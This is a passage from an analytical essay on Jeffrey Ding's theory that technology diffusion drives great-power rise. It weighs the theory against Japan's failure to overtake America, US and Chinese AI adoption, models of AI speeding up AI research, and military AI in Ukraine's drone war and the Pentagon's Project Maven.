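At market rates, Ding is right by a wide margin. But after adjusting for prices, China's economy was larger than that of the United States in 2024, which puts its score above 25, and the score would match Japan's peak once China's GDP reached 1.2 times the American figure. Ding's other evidence, that China is still further behind in efficiency, is sounder. But Kang also asks how fast China is catching up. He notes that Ding's own book attributes 78% of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, which would mean that China did much more than add factories and workers. Ding replies that the remaining gap is large, but that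 doesn't show how fast China can close it.

Kang's second explanation is politics, or culture in a broad sense. Japan's economy grew by just under 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Kang calculates that at 3% a year, its 2019 GDP would have been about $11 trillion (in 2010 dollars) instead of $6.2 trillion, and he blames the difference on a comfortable country's unwillingness to reform. Even Shinzo Abe, the most energetic prime minister in a generation, could not change the country's course. Kang also cites the fall in the number of Japanese students in the United States, from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, as a sign of complacency.

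The student figures date from after a decade of stagnation, so they may show a result of the slowdown and not its cause. Political resistance to reform is also more compatible with Ding's explanation than Kang suggests, because a government that protects small shops from larger rivals gives their owners less reason to computerize. Ding's reply focuses on how to measure power and does not address the argument about politics.

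Neither of them gives much weight to the financial crash. Japanese share prices began to collapse in 1990, land prices followed, and the banks carried bad loans for over a decade. American productivity growth picked up around 1995, after Japan's growth had already slowed sharply. Computers can therefore help explain why the gap widened in the later 1990s, but they explain poorly why Japan's boom ended.

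### Evidence from one failure and from many countries

A review from the Foundation for American Innovation calls the chapter on Japan "particularly effective" because no transition took place, and Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen consider it strong support for Ding's theory over leading-sector theory. They are right that a failure can be very informative. Britain and the United States had both important new industries and widespread use of new technology when they rose, so either could have been responsible for their success, whereas Japan had only the industries.

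Japan's failure is strong evidence for Ding's theory only if it was much more likely under that theory than under leading-sector theory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Japan had a 70% chance of overtaking the United States under leading-sector theory and a 20% chance under Ding's. Failure was then 30% likely under the first and 80% likely under the second, so someone who had thought the two equally plausible should now give Ding's about 73%. But if Japan's population and the coming crash had cut those chances to 10% and 5%, failure was nearly certain under both theories, and the same person should move only from 50% to 51%. Kang's objection is therefore serious, because if he is right about Japan's prospects, the case hardly tests either theory.

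At most, Japan's case refutes the claim that dominating new industries is enough to become a leading power. It can't show that widespread use of computers is enough, because Japan didn't have it. Wei and Solingen observe that the countries best at spreading technology don't always become leading powers. Japan and the United States also differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of software engineers.

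A statistical chapter in Ding's book should help with this last problem. According to Wei and Solingen, it extends the analysis of software engineering skills and computerization from the great powers to a broader sample of countries. Ding uses the historical cases to trace how the process worked and the statistics to assess whether the same connection holds elsewhere. Drezner, who has several complaints about the book, accepts that its quantitative evidence supports the thesis.

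Any such test is difficult because rich countries tend to have more of everything. In *ICT Use in the Developing World*, Chinn and Fairlie (2010) found that the use of personal computers and the internet across 161 countries was associated with income, human capital, telephone density, legal quality, banking development and the share of young dependants in the population. A country with good universities is likely to have working telephones and reliable courts too, so a researcher has to compare countries that are alike in these respects before crediting software courses.

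Human capital is the hardest of these to separate, since a country that trains many software engineers usually educates everyone else fairly well. The comparison of Britain and Russia in 1914 had the same problem with electricians. Cause and effect may also run the other way. When firms buy computers, they create jobs for programmers, students notice, and universities open more courses. Measuring course offerings several years before measuring computer adoption would reduce this problem, though universities can also anticipate demand.

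A link between skills and computer use would also support only the first half of Ding's theory. The second half is that a great power that uses computers more widely than its rivals will pull ahead of them in productivity. Most countries in a broad sample are not great powers, so the evidence for that half still comes from three historical cases.

### Which institutions, and who chooses them

Wei and Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which institutions spread a technology well. Otherwise a researcher can look at a country where computers spread, find some schools there and credit them for it. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify them. He writes that the institutions have varied by period, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes in industrial Britain to computer science degrees in the United States, but that they all widened the supply of people with the relevant engineering knowledge.

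This concession weakens Ding's argument more than he seems to think. If skill infrastructure means whatever widened the supply of engineers, it can't independently explain why the supply widened. It can still explain why technology spread, but only if someone counts the engineers first. Horowitz's concept of organizational capital has much the same weakness and the same remedy.

Ding suggests, more specifically, that decentralized systems may adapt better to changing demand for skills. The contrast between American universities and Japan's education ministry fits this idea. Germany before 1914 fits it badly, because its states ran their own universities and the country still concentrated on research chemists more than the United States did. Seow reads the book as a history of governments that actively designed curricula and coordinated supply chains. Perhaps the state has to pay for the schools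 without deciding what they teach, as Congress did with the land-grant colleges, but that is a guess from a handful of cases.

Wei and Solingen also ask whether diffusion can be understood one country at a time. A country may depend on foreign platforms and suppliers, and the leading power may allow its technology to spread or try to stop it. Ding's response in the roundtable doesn't address this point, though he had already accepted part of it in his Economic Innovation Group interview, where he said that even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity advances from abroad. Japanese firms, for example, sold memory chips to American computer makers, and cheaper memory lowered the price of computers for American offices. Japan's success in a leading sector may therefore have helped the United States to computerize. If so, the two countries are not separate tests of two theories.

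Drezner objects that Ding's theory leaves out politics. Widespread adoption creates winners and losers, yet governments in the book seem to face no hard choices. Ding replies briefly that a policy for one leading industry has a few beneficiaries who know they benefit, while the benefits of spreading a technology are scattered among people who may never notice them. A chip maker will lobby for a subsidy, but thousands of shopkeepers who would gain from better software courses at the local college will not. From 1987 the American government subsidized Sematech, a consortium of chip makers, in response to Japanese competition, while American universities were expanding computer science for their own reasons. The United States seems to have succeeded even though its leaders had not adopted Ding's view of what mattered. This supports his theory of growth but makes it less clear how a government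 should use it.

Drezner objects that people recognize general-purpose technologies only in hindsight. Ding responds by pointing to attempts to identify them early. Sergio Petralia counts how many different classes of technology appear among the patents that use a technology's vocabulary. The European Commission has drawn up a list of key enabling technologies. Ding has also used patent citations, reasoning that if patents in many fields cite machine learning, many fields are building on it. These indicators are sensible, and they answer the claim that nothing can be said in advance. But patents reflect what inventors hope will be useful. About 25 years ago, many people expected nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, to transform the economy, and Ding himself cites nanotechnology as a reason for humility. A convincing indicator would have given nanotechnology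 a low score at that time and computers a high score in 1970.

The long delay troubles Drezner more. If one economy overtakes another because of causes that began decades earlier, even the best strategy may come too late, and few politicians can think that far ahead. Ding's counterexample is the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that included programmes to train scientists and engineers, though he adds that the government has to implement them fully. He also thinks leaders can use a theory to learn what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students, who add to the number of AI engineers in the United States.

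At the end of his response he loses patience with the question and quotes a line from the television series *Mad Men*, "That's what the money is for!" He writes that his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers, and that policymakers can do theirs. This is a fair defence of the theory, because an explanation can be true and still be inconvenient, but Drezner's problem remains. A president who took office in 1981, spent heavily on computer science departments and served two full terms would have left the White House about six years before American productivity growth picked up.

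## The United States and China in artificial intelligence

Ding ended his book with a forecast that the United States was better placed than China to lead in AI, because it could train more of the ordinary engineers who put a technology to work. Many people in Washington feared instead that China would win the race to invent AI. Leading-sector theory also implies an American advantage, since American companies make the best AI models and design the best chips. Power-transition theory concerns when China's economy will draw level with America's, so AI matters to it mainly through growth, and it does not predict which country will lead in AI.

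Ding's theory and leading-sector theory made different predictions about Japan, but both favor the United States in AI, so American success over the next twenty years would fit both and would not help researchers choose between them. Their predictions would differ only if China took the lead in models and chips while American firms still used AI more widely, or the other way round.

### Models and chips

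*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) is a recent example of leading-sector reasoning. It proposes measuring a nation's power in AI by its total computing capacity and by how many frontier models, the most advanced of their generation, the nation can field. It compares AI to air power, where a few fighters of the newest generation can beat a larger fleet of old ones. The paper lists a skilled workforce among the limits on growth, but its measure does not count the factories or hospitals that use AI. Computing capacity captures some of this use indirectly, because companies need chips to serve users as well as to train models.

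The United States has a small lead in AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. That is a short lead for a theory in which the pioneer earns monopoly profits for years. German dye makers, by comparison, kept their near-monopoly for decades. Chinese companies also give away much of what they make, which makes it harder for others to charge high prices. DeepSeek released its model under an open-source licence and offers a free chatbot, according to The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate*. The United States could therefore dominate the sector without earning the monopoly profits described in the theory.

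The American lead in chips looks more durable. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an April 2025 conversation with Wang (2025), Ding said that many Chinese companies would still prefer chips from the American firm Nvidia, partly because developers know its software. He added that the Chinese company Huawei had repeatedly announced chips to match Nvidia's and then fallen short, and that there were doubts about its chips' efficiency and energy costs. But American export controls, though meant to protect a leading sector, keep Huawei's biggest competitor out of its home market. Ding expects Huawei to gain customers as a result, reinvest the money and eventually wear away Nvidia's advantage.

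### Engineers and "AI Plus"

Ding favors the United States because, as he told Wang, it has more institutions that can train ordinary AI engineers and closer links between universities and industry. In earlier work he counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found nearly 160 in the United States and about 30 in China. This count suits his theory better than a ranking of the best laboratories would. However, it predates the present boom, and one conference paper is only an indirect sign that a university can teach large numbers of students to adapt AI models for businesses.

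Ding also points to cloud computing, which lets firms rent computers over the internet instead of buying them. Many Chinese companies still don't use it, which will make it hard for them to build AI into their daily work. He calls this a diffusion deficit. He added that it was still very early to judge how well China would adopt AI at scale.

The Chinese government seems to agree that use matters. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set targets for AI agents and other intelligent products to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The policy doesn't specify whether the rate refers to people, firms, devices or tasks, which could produce very different figures.

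China has thus adopted something like the policy that Ding's theory recommends, while he complains in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues that American policymakers are fixated on stopping inventions from leaking to China. His theory predicts fairly clearly that, if skills are the bottleneck, targets should achieve little unless China also trains the engineers. Reports that the targets have been met won't show whether this is right, because officials can usually claim to have met a vague target.

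### Counting users

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) provides the most comparable figures. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images. In the first quarter of 2026, the American share was 31.3%, which ranked 21st in the world, while the United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1%. Microsoft's printed table omits China, but The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* reports a Chinese share of 16.4%. The American share rose to 33.0% in the second quarter, still 21st, according to *Microsoft Report* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng.

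The low American rank supports Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and using it. It doesn't count against his forecast, because he compares great powers with one another, and the Emirates are not a great power. The American lead over China was growing. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports an earlier edition of the same estimates, which put the United States at 26.3% and China at 15.4% in the first half of 2025. Over the following months, the American share rose by five percentage points and the Chinese share by one.

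There is good reason to doubt the Chinese figure. Microsoft bases its estimates mainly on data from Windows computers and its own products, then adjusts for other devices and for internet access. The Straits Times notes that consolidated data for China were lacking, and many Chinese people use AI through domestic phone apps. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* points out that official Chinese statistics show much higher adoption. The China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that surveys internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population.

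The Chinese survey figure is better compared with American surveys than with Microsoft's 26.3% for the United States, which is based on computer data and would put China ahead. American surveys also give much higher figures than Microsoft does. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in August 2025 that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI.

| Method, mid-2025 | United States | China | American share ÷ Chinese share |
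|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's estimates | 26.3% | 15.4% | 1.7 |
| National surveys | 54.6% | 36.5% | 1.5 |

The United States leads by a roughly similar margin under both methods. The survey figures probably overstate its lead slightly, since the Chinese survey includes children and pensioners, who use AI less. In absolute numbers, China is far ahead, with more AI users than the United States has people.

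None of these figures shows what people use AI for. Forsal.pl explains that Microsoft's method counts one visit to any of 19 AI tools the same as daily use. A student who asked a chatbot for one joke therefore counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day, though only the engineer's use contributes much to national productivity.

Figures for firms would test Ding's theory more directly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. China has no public survey that asks its firms the same question at the same intervals. The European Union's survey is also hard to compare with the American one, because it covers only firms with at least ten employees and asks about a list of particular AI technologies, while the American survey includes the smallest employers and asks about recent use. A proper test of Ding's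 forecast would require asking matched samples of Chinese and American firms how many hours of work involve AI and what they have changed in order to use it.

### Does AI qualify, and how fast is it spreading?

Ding's theory applies to AI only if AI is a general-purpose technology. *Artificial Intelligence* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026), a study of adoption in Europe, describes a growing consensus among economists that it is. A general-purpose technology must keep improving, and AI clearly does. According to Microsoft, earlier models answered about 51% of questions on Japanese professional exams correctly, and recent ones answered over 90%. AI also has many different uses, since the same model can translate a contract, write a program or plan a lesson.

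The evidence that AI prompts changes in other technologies is thinner, and the best of it comes from software. Developers uploaded code to GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. Code changes linked to AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in showing such growth, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better software. Still, increases this large suggest that programmers have changed how they work.

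Most firms outside software have seen little benefit from AI so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Economists disagree widely about the long run, with estimates collected by Cette and colleagues ranging from an extra 0.1% to 2.5% a year.

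Ding would expect such small effects at this stage. But the effects would also be small if AI turned out to be a disappointment, so they don't yet support his view.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will spread slowly in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They accept that AI methods improve quickly, but developers still have to turn those methods into useful products, people have to learn when to trust them, and organizations have to change their habits and rules. Each step limits how fast AI can spread, especially in areas such as medicine and transport, where mistakes can kill people.

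Bick and his colleagues found that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years of its mass-market release, whereas personal computers had reached only about 20% after three years. Cette and colleagues also conclude that AI has spread faster overall than earlier general-purpose technologies, though very unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison ignores cost and intensity of use. A personal computer cost thousands of dollars and its owner had a reason to use it, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. According to early survey figures, generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

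Electricity gives a similar result. Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors' share of American factory horsepower rose by about 2.5 percentage points a year. The share of American firms using AI rose by four points in eight months, or about six a year, and at that pace half of them would be using it by early 2031. The rate for AI is more than twice as high, but the horsepower figure measured how much of a factory's work motors did, whereas the Census figure counts any firm that uses AI at all. A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like a factory owner who bought a motor and kept the belts. AI is probably easier to obtain than electricity was, because most firms already have computers and an internet connection, but there is little sign so far that firms are reorganizing faster.

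### When the two economies would draw level

For power-transition theory the important quantity is the gap between the two countries' growth rates. Let $r$ be China's GDP as a share of America's and $g$ the number of percentage points, written as a decimal, by which China grows faster each year. If $g$ stays constant, the years until the economies are equal are

$$T=\frac{\ln(1/r)}{g}$$

With $r$ at 0.65, $\ln(1/r)$ is about 0.43, so China would reach equality in about 22 years if the growth gap were two percentage points a year, and in about 29 years if it were 1.5 points. China would reach Organski and Kugler's 80% threshold much sooner, and equality on Beckley's measure much later.

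| China's growth advantage | Years to 80% of American GDP | Years to equal GDP | Years to an equal Beckley score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 7 | 14 | 37 |
| 2 points | 10 | 22 | 56 |
| 1.5 points | 14 | 29 | 75 |
| 1 point | 21 | 43 | 112 |

AI changes these dates only if it raises growth more in one country than in the other. If it raised growth by 2.5 points in both, the world would be much richer, but parity would come in the same year. If China would otherwise grow two points faster than the United States, an extra point of growth for the United States would delay parity from 22 years to 43, while an extra point for China would bring it forward to 14. If AI gave the United States more than two extra points, China would never catch up.

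The adoption figures suggest a smaller difference. American use is roughly one and a half times Chinese use, so if each country's gain is proportional to its share of users, AI that added 1.5 points to American growth would add one point to Chinese growth. The gap would narrow from 2 points to 1.5, and parity would come about seven years later. If AI adds only 0.1 points a year, the lowest of the estimates, the delay would be months. These assumptions are crude, since a country with fewer users today may have more to gain later, but they show that ordinary differences in adoption would delay China overtaking the United States by years rather than prevent it.

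Exchange rates can also shift the date at which China's GDP would match America's by several years. China's GDP was about three-quarters of America's in 2021 and is now about 65%, although China's economy grew faster over the period, according to official figures. American inflation and a strong dollar account for much of the change. If China's economy grows two percentage points a year faster than America's, a fall of that size delays parity by about seven years. A shift of a few years in the parity date is therefore weak evidence that AI has helped or hurt either economy.

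AI might weaken a premise of Organski's theory, that latecomers with large populations will overtake early starters. If AI agents do a growing share of the work, a country's output will depend less on its number of workers and more on its chips and electricity. China's population, four times that of the United States, would then matter less. That wouldn't necessarily favour the United States, since China generates more than twice as much electricity.

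### If AI supplies the engineers

Ding assumes in his forecast that people will still have to fit AI to each workplace. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might spread by replicating itself, which calls that assumption into question. Ding doesn't address this in his reply in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, although it may be the most important question for his forecast. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, an AI agent can write some of the software that connects it to a company's records. Once one agent can do the job, the company can run many copies of it.

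Suppose, hypothetically, that American engineers can do three units a year of the work of fitting AI to particular uses, and Chinese engineers can do one. If each country also runs agents that do ten units, the totals are 13 and 11, and the American lead of three to one almost disappears. If the United States can run twice as many agents as China, the totals are 23 and 11, and the lead is large again, but it now comes from computing power rather than from schools. Leading-sector theorists would see this as support for their view, since access to chips would determine which country spreads the technology as well as which one makes it.

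South Korea offers some evidence that better models can spread without many more engineers. The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributes much of an earlier surge to improvements in the models' Korean. The Decoder reports that an early OpenAI model scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam and GPT-5 scored 100. A fashion for AI pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli also brought in millions of new users. But these were mostly individuals using a chatbot, which doesn't require engineers the way rebuilding a bank's systems does.

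The European evidence suggests that a lack of skills still holds firms back. Cette and colleagues compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Industries with more computer training and more organizational capital (investment in how firms organize their work) adopted more AI. Adoption was lower in industries with more obstacles such as missing data, missing expertise and incompatible systems. The link between these obstacles and lower adoption grew stronger over time, while the link with cost grew weaker. The study can't fully separate cause from effect, because firms that try to use AI discover shortages they hadn't noticed. It also ends in 2025, when AI agents were much less capable.

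American employers also still seem to need programmers. The number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to about 2.2 million, according to Microsoft, and in March 2026 it was still about 4% higher than a year before. When software becomes cheaper to write, firms may want more of it. The skill in short supply may be changing from writing code to deciding what an agent should do and checking its work. If so, Ding's theory would still hold, but the number of people with computer science training would be a poorer guide to which country leads.

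Some of the remaining obstacles are mainly organizational. An AI agent can write the code to link a hospital's records, but it can't persuade the hospital's departments to share them. The ability to secure that cooperation is closer to Horowitz's organizational capital than to Ding's skill infrastructure. No theory gives a strong reason to expect either the United States or China to have more organizational capital across its whole economy.

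### If AI speeds up AI research

AI could also make the forecasts wrong by helping to build its successors. The leading laboratory and its country might then pull further ahead each year. This would give them the lasting first-mover advantage that Horowitz doubted AI would provide.

On 17 September 2026 the American company Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its Claude models perform. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a way for the public to follow progress inside AI companies. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, Claude "leads" the work, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the research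 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

Part of this striking rise may come from where the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is drawn, because a modest improvement can move many similar tasks across it at about the same time. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge work done by AI carries risks.

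The share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the other work, which could raise the figure, but people still have to supervise the work it leads, which would lower it.

Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper is dated two days before Anthropic's figures, ask how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in researchers or computing power. In their model, better AI increases research effort, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

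$$\rho\times\varepsilon\times\kappa>1$$

Here $\rho$ is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They take both to triple each year, so $\rho$ is 1. The quantity $\kappa$ is the number of points AI gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1. They put it at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Finally, $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

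One estimate of how close the industry is to this threshold compares two Claude models 16 index points apart, the older from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive, while the evidence for the older one showed no clear benefit. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point. This makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56, well short of the threshold of 1, even with an estimate from the engineers that was probably too high. Claude's share of Anthropic's research also suggests a value below 1. Anthropic's models had been gaining at least five index points every six months, so a 1.35-fold speed-up over six months would be at most about 6% a point.

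The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, $\rho$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a return of 9% would already be enough. But a wider survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points is about 4% a point, below either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect $\varepsilon$ to be rising, since recent models help researchers far more than early ones did.

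The same threshold affects whether a lead shrinks or grows. Suppose two countries have equal inputs and separate research, but one has algorithms twice as efficient. Let $s$ be the percentage by which new discoveries increase when existing efficiency rises by 1%, counting all the feedback. The leader's growth rate is then $2^{\,s-1}$ times the follower's. At $s=0.8$, the leader grows about 13% more slowly and the follower catches up. At $s=1.2$, it grows about 15% faster and the gap widens without limit. This is why Cunningham and colleagues think a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power between firms or states.

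American and Chinese research is connected, however, because researchers in both countries read the same papers and developers anywhere can study the models that Chinese companies release. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a similar model to several research groups and finds that shared improvements can make their collective progress self-amplifying even when no group could achieve this alone. In that case, AI would advance faster in both countries, and the leading country's advantage might not grow.

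The effect of export controls then depends largely on whether borrowed ideas work without a large number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly at very large scale. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms add nothing once computing power for training becomes the limit. A Chinese laboratory could then read every American paper and still fall behind for lack of chips, which is the best argument for export controls in any of this work. If the advances also work at small scale, the controls would slow China much less.

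Even a very large lead in AI might not change the parity date. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in narrow areas such as software and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right, than in messier work. One country could then be far ahead in anything that depends on software while its GDP grew much as before, and a power-transition theorist who measured power by GDP would miss the lead.

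## Military AI in Ukraine and the United States

A country's lead in AI models does little for its armed forces until they change how they work to use it. In his 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz tried to work out which forces would manage this. He called AI an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. It could steer a vehicle without an operator, interpret information such as video, or help commanders coordinate many units.

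He thought that no armed force had yet used AI in a way that counted as a military innovation. Adoption-capacity theory explains how proven ways of fighting spread, so it was hard to apply to AI, and he reduced it to three questions: how the technology might change warfare, which forces could reorganize to use it and which would resist, and how quickly it would spread. The answers affect one another. For example, the machine gun helped attackers when only one side had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War.

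### Two scenarios and their winners

Training an advanced algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, which favours the rich, but the finished software runs on far less. Horowitz therefore described two scenarios for how quickly AI would spread, without committing to either.

| | Military AI stays close to commercial AI | Military AI needs secret research or very costly computing |
|---|---|---|
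| Spread | Fast | Slow |
| First-mover advantage | Small | Large |
| Likely winners | Many advanced economies, including fast followers | Today's leading powers, if they can reorganize |
| Horowitz's example | Image recognition | Managing a battle at machine speed |

He expected that if everyone could get similar algorithms, numbers and organization would matter more than the quality of each weapon. In France in 1940, both sides had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had found a better way to combine them.

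Some of his likely winners were middle powers such as Australia, Canada and many European countries, which have plenty of capital but struggle to recruit soldiers because their wages are high or their populations small. A machine that does a soldier's work is worth more to them than to a country with millions of young men to call up.

Horowitz expected adoption within a military to depend partly on whose careers the technology threatened. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have algorithms search drone video for people and vehicles, which didn't threaten the careers of senior officers. The X-47B was an experimental jet that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier without a pilot. A stealthy, armed version might have flown missions that fighter pilots regarded as their own. The US Navy instead funded the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker that refuels crewed fighters. Horowitz blamed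 bureaucratic resistance and thought the choice might prove an early sign of American decline.

The case is less clear than he suggests, because the navy did need a tanker. Its fighters were spending much of their flying time refuelling one another. But his argument fits well with the US Air Force's later decision to use its new armed drones as wingmen for crewed fighters, which keeps a pilot in charge. The first of these drones flew in August 2025.

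### Ukraine's drones

Horowitz did not name Ukraine as a likely winner. It was short of soldiers after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but it was also poor. It has still built one of the world's largest drone industries, though its exact size is not known outside the government. Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, reports the president's claim of 10 million a year and his target of 20 million. Independent analysts' estimates are much lower, at about 4 million in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*.

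Part of the gap probably exists because factories could make more drones than anyone has ordered. At the start of 2026 the defence ministry planned for over 7 million drones that year, or nearly 20,000 a day. 24 Канал's *Украина планирует произвести 7 миллионов дронов в 2026 году* (2026) quotes Andrii Tkachuk, a Ukrainian major and political scientist, who thought industry could make that many but was unsure who would pay. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that by October the ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as by the same point a year earlier, and had received almost 3.7 times as many. These figures cover one agency's purchases, not the country's output as the headline suggests.

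Most of the drones are FPV ("first-person view") models, which a pilot steers into the target using the onboard camera. They cost a few hundred dollars each, and their makers use civilian motors, cameras and batteries, many of them Chinese. Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament who is now a soldier, says in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that Russian assault groups once numbered in the dozens and now often consist of only a few men. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

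Ukraine reorganized its forces around the drone as well. In 2024 it made the Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch, which gave drone officers the kind of career path that Stephen Rosen thought peacetime innovation required. Units now earn points by submitting video of their hits and spend the points in an online market, so a drone that works gets more orders within weeks. UA.News reports that the ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, about six a day, and that nearly 91% came from Ukrainian companies. The Royal Navy, by contrast, could not afford to replace its early carriers after learning what was wrong with them.

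Ukraine only partly fits Horowitz's expectation about rich states with few recruits. It supplies the soldiers and the factories, while richer states supply much of the money, including about $5.8 billion in German support in 2026, according to TechRadar. Each drone still needs someone to fly it, and other people have to repair the drones and carry them to the front. The new branch ran a large campaign in autumn 2025 to recruit people for these jobs.

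Tkachuk told 24 Канал that Ukraine had lost its advantage in 2025 and needed to win it back. Russia had expanded drone production, formed its own drone branch and made wide use of drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russian output at 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. Ukraine has an interest in giving a low figure, but if this one is right, Russia caught up while making far fewer drones than Ukraine.

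Drone warfare has also spread to groups much weaker than Russia. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones, although most of the growth came before those reports. So far, the cartels have gained human skill from war zones rather than knowledge of AI.

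### How much of this is AI?

Ukraine's drone war depends mostly on human skill. Horowitz's definition of AI excludes machines that a person steers remotely, and pilots steer most first-person-view (FPV) drones all the way to the target. With AI guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software follows its image, so the drone can finish the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link over the last few hundred metres.

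Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. If a drone costs $c$, the guidance module costs $m$ and the chance of a hit is $p$, the average cost of a hit is

$$\frac{c+m}{p}$$

A $500 drone with a 15% chance of hitting its target costs about $3,300 per hit. A guidance kit that raised the chance to 75% would lower the cost per hit if the kit cost less than $2,000. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the American-German company Auterion about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, or roughly $1,500 each. At that price, a hit would cost about $2,700, a fifth less than without the kit. The larger saving would be in the crew's time, because a pilot would need an average of 1.3 flights per hit instead of 6.7.

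Those 33,000 kits could equip only about 0.8% of the 4 million drones that analysts think Ukraine made in 2025. The share with AI guidance must be higher, since Ukrainian firms also make modules, and it should rise as modules get cheaper. But controlling a drone by cable also defeats jamming, without any AI, and armies will buy whichever works. Ukraine is therefore much better evidence about the spread of cheap drones than about AI.

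### From Maven to GenAI.mil

The American armed forces accepted Maven as easily as Horowitz expected, but there was resistance at its supplier, Google. The company provided image recognition for the project, but thousands of its employees protested in 2018, and it let the contract lapse the following year. Other firms took over, mainly the data-analysis company Palantir. Maven grew from a tool for searching video into a system that combines reports from satellites, drones and radars and helps officers choose targets. In May 2024 the Pentagon agreed to pay Palantir up to $480 million for it, and a year later raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. By then it had more than 20,000 users.

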